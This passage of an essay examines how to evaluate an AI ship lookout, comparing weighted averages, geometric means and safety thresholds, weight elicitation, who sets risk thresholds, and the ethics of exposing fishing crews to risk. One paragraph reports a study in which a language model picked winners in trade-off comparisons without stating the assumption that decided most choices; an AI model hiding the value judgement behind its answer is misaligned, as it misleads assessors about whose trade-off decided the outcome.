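The average favours A because its popularity makes up for its failure on safety. B would win if safety had more than about 53% of the weight, but the average could still rank other pairs wrongly. Even with 90% of the weight on safety, a lookout that scored 1 for preference and 0.69 for safety would average 0.72. It would beat a lookout that scored 0 for preference and 0.75 for safety, which would average 0.675, although only the second meets the safety requirement.

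*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a framework for software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that a weighted average in which every quality has some weight cannot guarantee that the winner is better on the most critical quality. A system that scores 0 on that quality and 1 on all the others averages 1 minus the critical quality's weight. A system with the same score on every quality ranks below it if that score is above 0 but lower than this average.

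A low score reduces the total more when the scores are multiplied instead of added. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) combines scores this way, using a geometric mean, to judge whether AI agents are ready for use. With equal weights, lookout A gets √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.60, and B gets √(0.5 × 0.75), or 0.61, so B ranks slightly higher. But if A's preference score rose to 0.95, its total would be 0.62 and it would rank first again. The framework therefore adds blocking rules, which cap the total of any agent that breaks them at a level too low to pass.

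### Finding out what weights people have

Weights are still useful for choosing between acceptable systems, and they should reflect what the people concerned want. People find it hard to put a number on the importance of a criterion such as quiet alerts, so analysts often ask for comparisons instead. In the analytic hierarchy process, a person says how many times more important one criterion is than another, and the analyst calculates weights from the answers. Comparing every pair of seven criteria takes 21 judgements, but this falls to 11 if each criterion is compared only with the most and least important ones.

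Shorter lists of comparisons are more exposed to individual mistakes. *Stability of Ranking-Dependent Pair-Wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk, 2026) simulated such mistakes for three short methods. When all comparisons were equally prone to error, comparing every criterion with the top two distorted the weights least. When criteria of similar importance were much harder to compare, starting with the pairs furthest apart worked better. No real experts took part, so the simulation cannot show which pattern of mistakes ships' officers would make.

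An analyst can also infer weights from choices between whole systems. An officer who chooses lookout B over A must give safety more than 53% of the weight, if a weighted average describes the officer's values at all. Each further choice narrows the range. Pan, Xia and colleagues (*When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, 2026) tried this on 80 people who had compared AI answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They used at most four difficult choices per person, 180 in total, and found weights consistent with the choices of 78 people.

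Those weights then predicted the winner in 110 comparisons that had been undecided. The person had expressed a clear overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights contradicted it in 16, or 15%. The error rate was 0.7% where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on one, so that no weights were needed. The weights are least accurate on the hard trade-offs, where people most need help from them.

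If nobody states a rule for trade-offs, the evaluator may supply one without saying so. Pan, Xia and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6.1-sol 400 comparisons in which each answer was better on some criteria. It named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that decided the choice. An assessor who asks a language model for "the best lookout overall" could therefore receive an answer that depends on a trade-off between safety and convenience, without learning whose trade-off it was.

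The team also notes that a weighted average cannot express a veto. An officer who would reject any lookout that scores below 0.7 for safety, however pleasant it is to use, needs a separate rule.

### A threshold first, then preference

That rule is to remove every system that fails the safety requirement, then choose among the rest by preference. Lookout A is removed because its safety score is 0.4, so B is chosen whatever the officers think of it. If a third lookout, C, scored 0.6 for preference and 0.71 for safety, C would be chosen. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends this order for financial software, and compares the requirement with an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. By that standard, a lookout must pass the 30,000-encounter test. If there is more than one requirement, each needs a longer test,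 because two separate results at 95% confidence do not give 95% confidence in both. Testing each of two requirements at 97.5% would give that confidence, but would take about 36,900 clean encounters per requirement.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice to industrial operators, applies the same principle to explanations. A credible rationale can help an operator review the advice, but it cannot override a failed safety check.

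One weakness of the rule is that it gives B no credit for being safer than C once both have passed the threshold. British regulators have long used a scheme that avoids this. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, it comes from the Executive's 1992 document on nuclear power stations. As Risktec summarises it, the scheme divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances, and those in the bottom band need no further reduction. In the middle band, a company should reduce the risk unless the cost is out of proportion to the benefit. If B and C both fell in the middle band, a slightly more popular display would not be a good enough reason for the company to choose C.

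#### Who sets the threshold

The requirement of 0.7 is itself a value judgement, so the rule has only moved preference to an earlier stage. Small changes at that stage can have large effects. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates AI agents using a score and a set of minimum requirements, found that loosening its safety requirement by one point changed 13 final ratings.

A weighted score still requires somebody to choose the weights, and it makes the minimum requirement harder to see. A threshold set before testing at least commits people to a level of risk before they know which product it will exclude.

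If preference is to serve as a safety standard, it matters whose preference it is. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that elected representatives, regulators and experts largely set the thresholds for older safety-critical systems in the United States, whereas AI developers now seek to set their own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than on how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed one developer's safety framework, found no evidence that the company had asked the public what risks were acceptable, and gave it 0% on that point.

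Experts are more willing to involve outsiders. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set intolerable risk thresholds. For the lookout, a maritime regulator could set the threshold after hearing from officers and fishing crews. The developer could supply evidence about what is technically possible, but should not have a vote.

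#### When no system passes

If every lookout fails, the company will be tempted to lower the requirement until one passes. The financial framework forbids relaxing a threshold after seeing test errors, because the threshold would then be set to fit the product. It instead allows a failed system restricted uses, such as assisting a person who checks its output or handling only the cases where its errors matter little. On the ship, a lookout that failed in fog could run only in clear weather, or an officer could keep a full watch while the company collected more data.

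Rejecting every AI lookout can be more dangerous than using one if ships' officers on their own miss more hazards than the best AI lookout does. A shipping company could then reasonably use that lookout as an aid, provided that tests show officers and the lookout together miss fewer hazards than officers alone.

The people who set the bound may have made a mistake, so they should be able to revise it. They should do so publicly and give reasons that do not depend on which product would benefit, and the company should then run a new test.

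### Those who benefit and those who are exposed

Even a well-informed preference may come from the wrong people. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision, then looking for ethically problematic combinations of these roles, of which the lookout case has several.

| Group | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
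|---|---|---|---|
| Managers of the shipping line | No | Yes, through lower costs | Yes |
| Officers on watch | Yes | Yes, through easier watches | Only if managers ask them |
| Fishing crews | Yes | Only if collisions become rarer | No |
| The regulator | No | No | Yes |

The managers decide and benefit without being exposed to the risk, and the fishing crews who are exposed have no part in the decision. Counting preferences would not correct this. If the fleet's 1,500 watch officers all favoured the lookout and 300 fishers on its routes all opposed it, the lookout would still have 83% support. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI for the courts, where companies have wide discretion over their own risk management and may avoid asking who is entitled to decide.

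Consent seems a better standard than a vote, but it is difficult to apply. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that contract theories of morality could extend their usual test to risks by requiring everyone involved to consent. Taken literally, this requirement gives every fisher a veto, and the ship will also pass boats whose crews nobody has been able to ask. The company could instead judge what a reasonable crew would accept, but it would then no longer be relying on the crew's own preference.

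Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. Hansson would allow the exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The fishing crews could benefit if the lookout made cargo ships less likely to hit them. To find out whether it does, the assessors would have to compare how often small boats go undetected with and without the lookout. The ship's officers' enthusiasm for the lookout could not replace that comparison.

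The crews' association might also agree to accept the lookout in return for free radar reflectors, which make small boats easier to detect, and a right to see the records of misses. Such an agreement would carry moral weight, but only for the risk the crews had accepted. If they accepted 1 miss in 10,000 and the recordings later showed 1 in 1,000, the company would need to ask them again.
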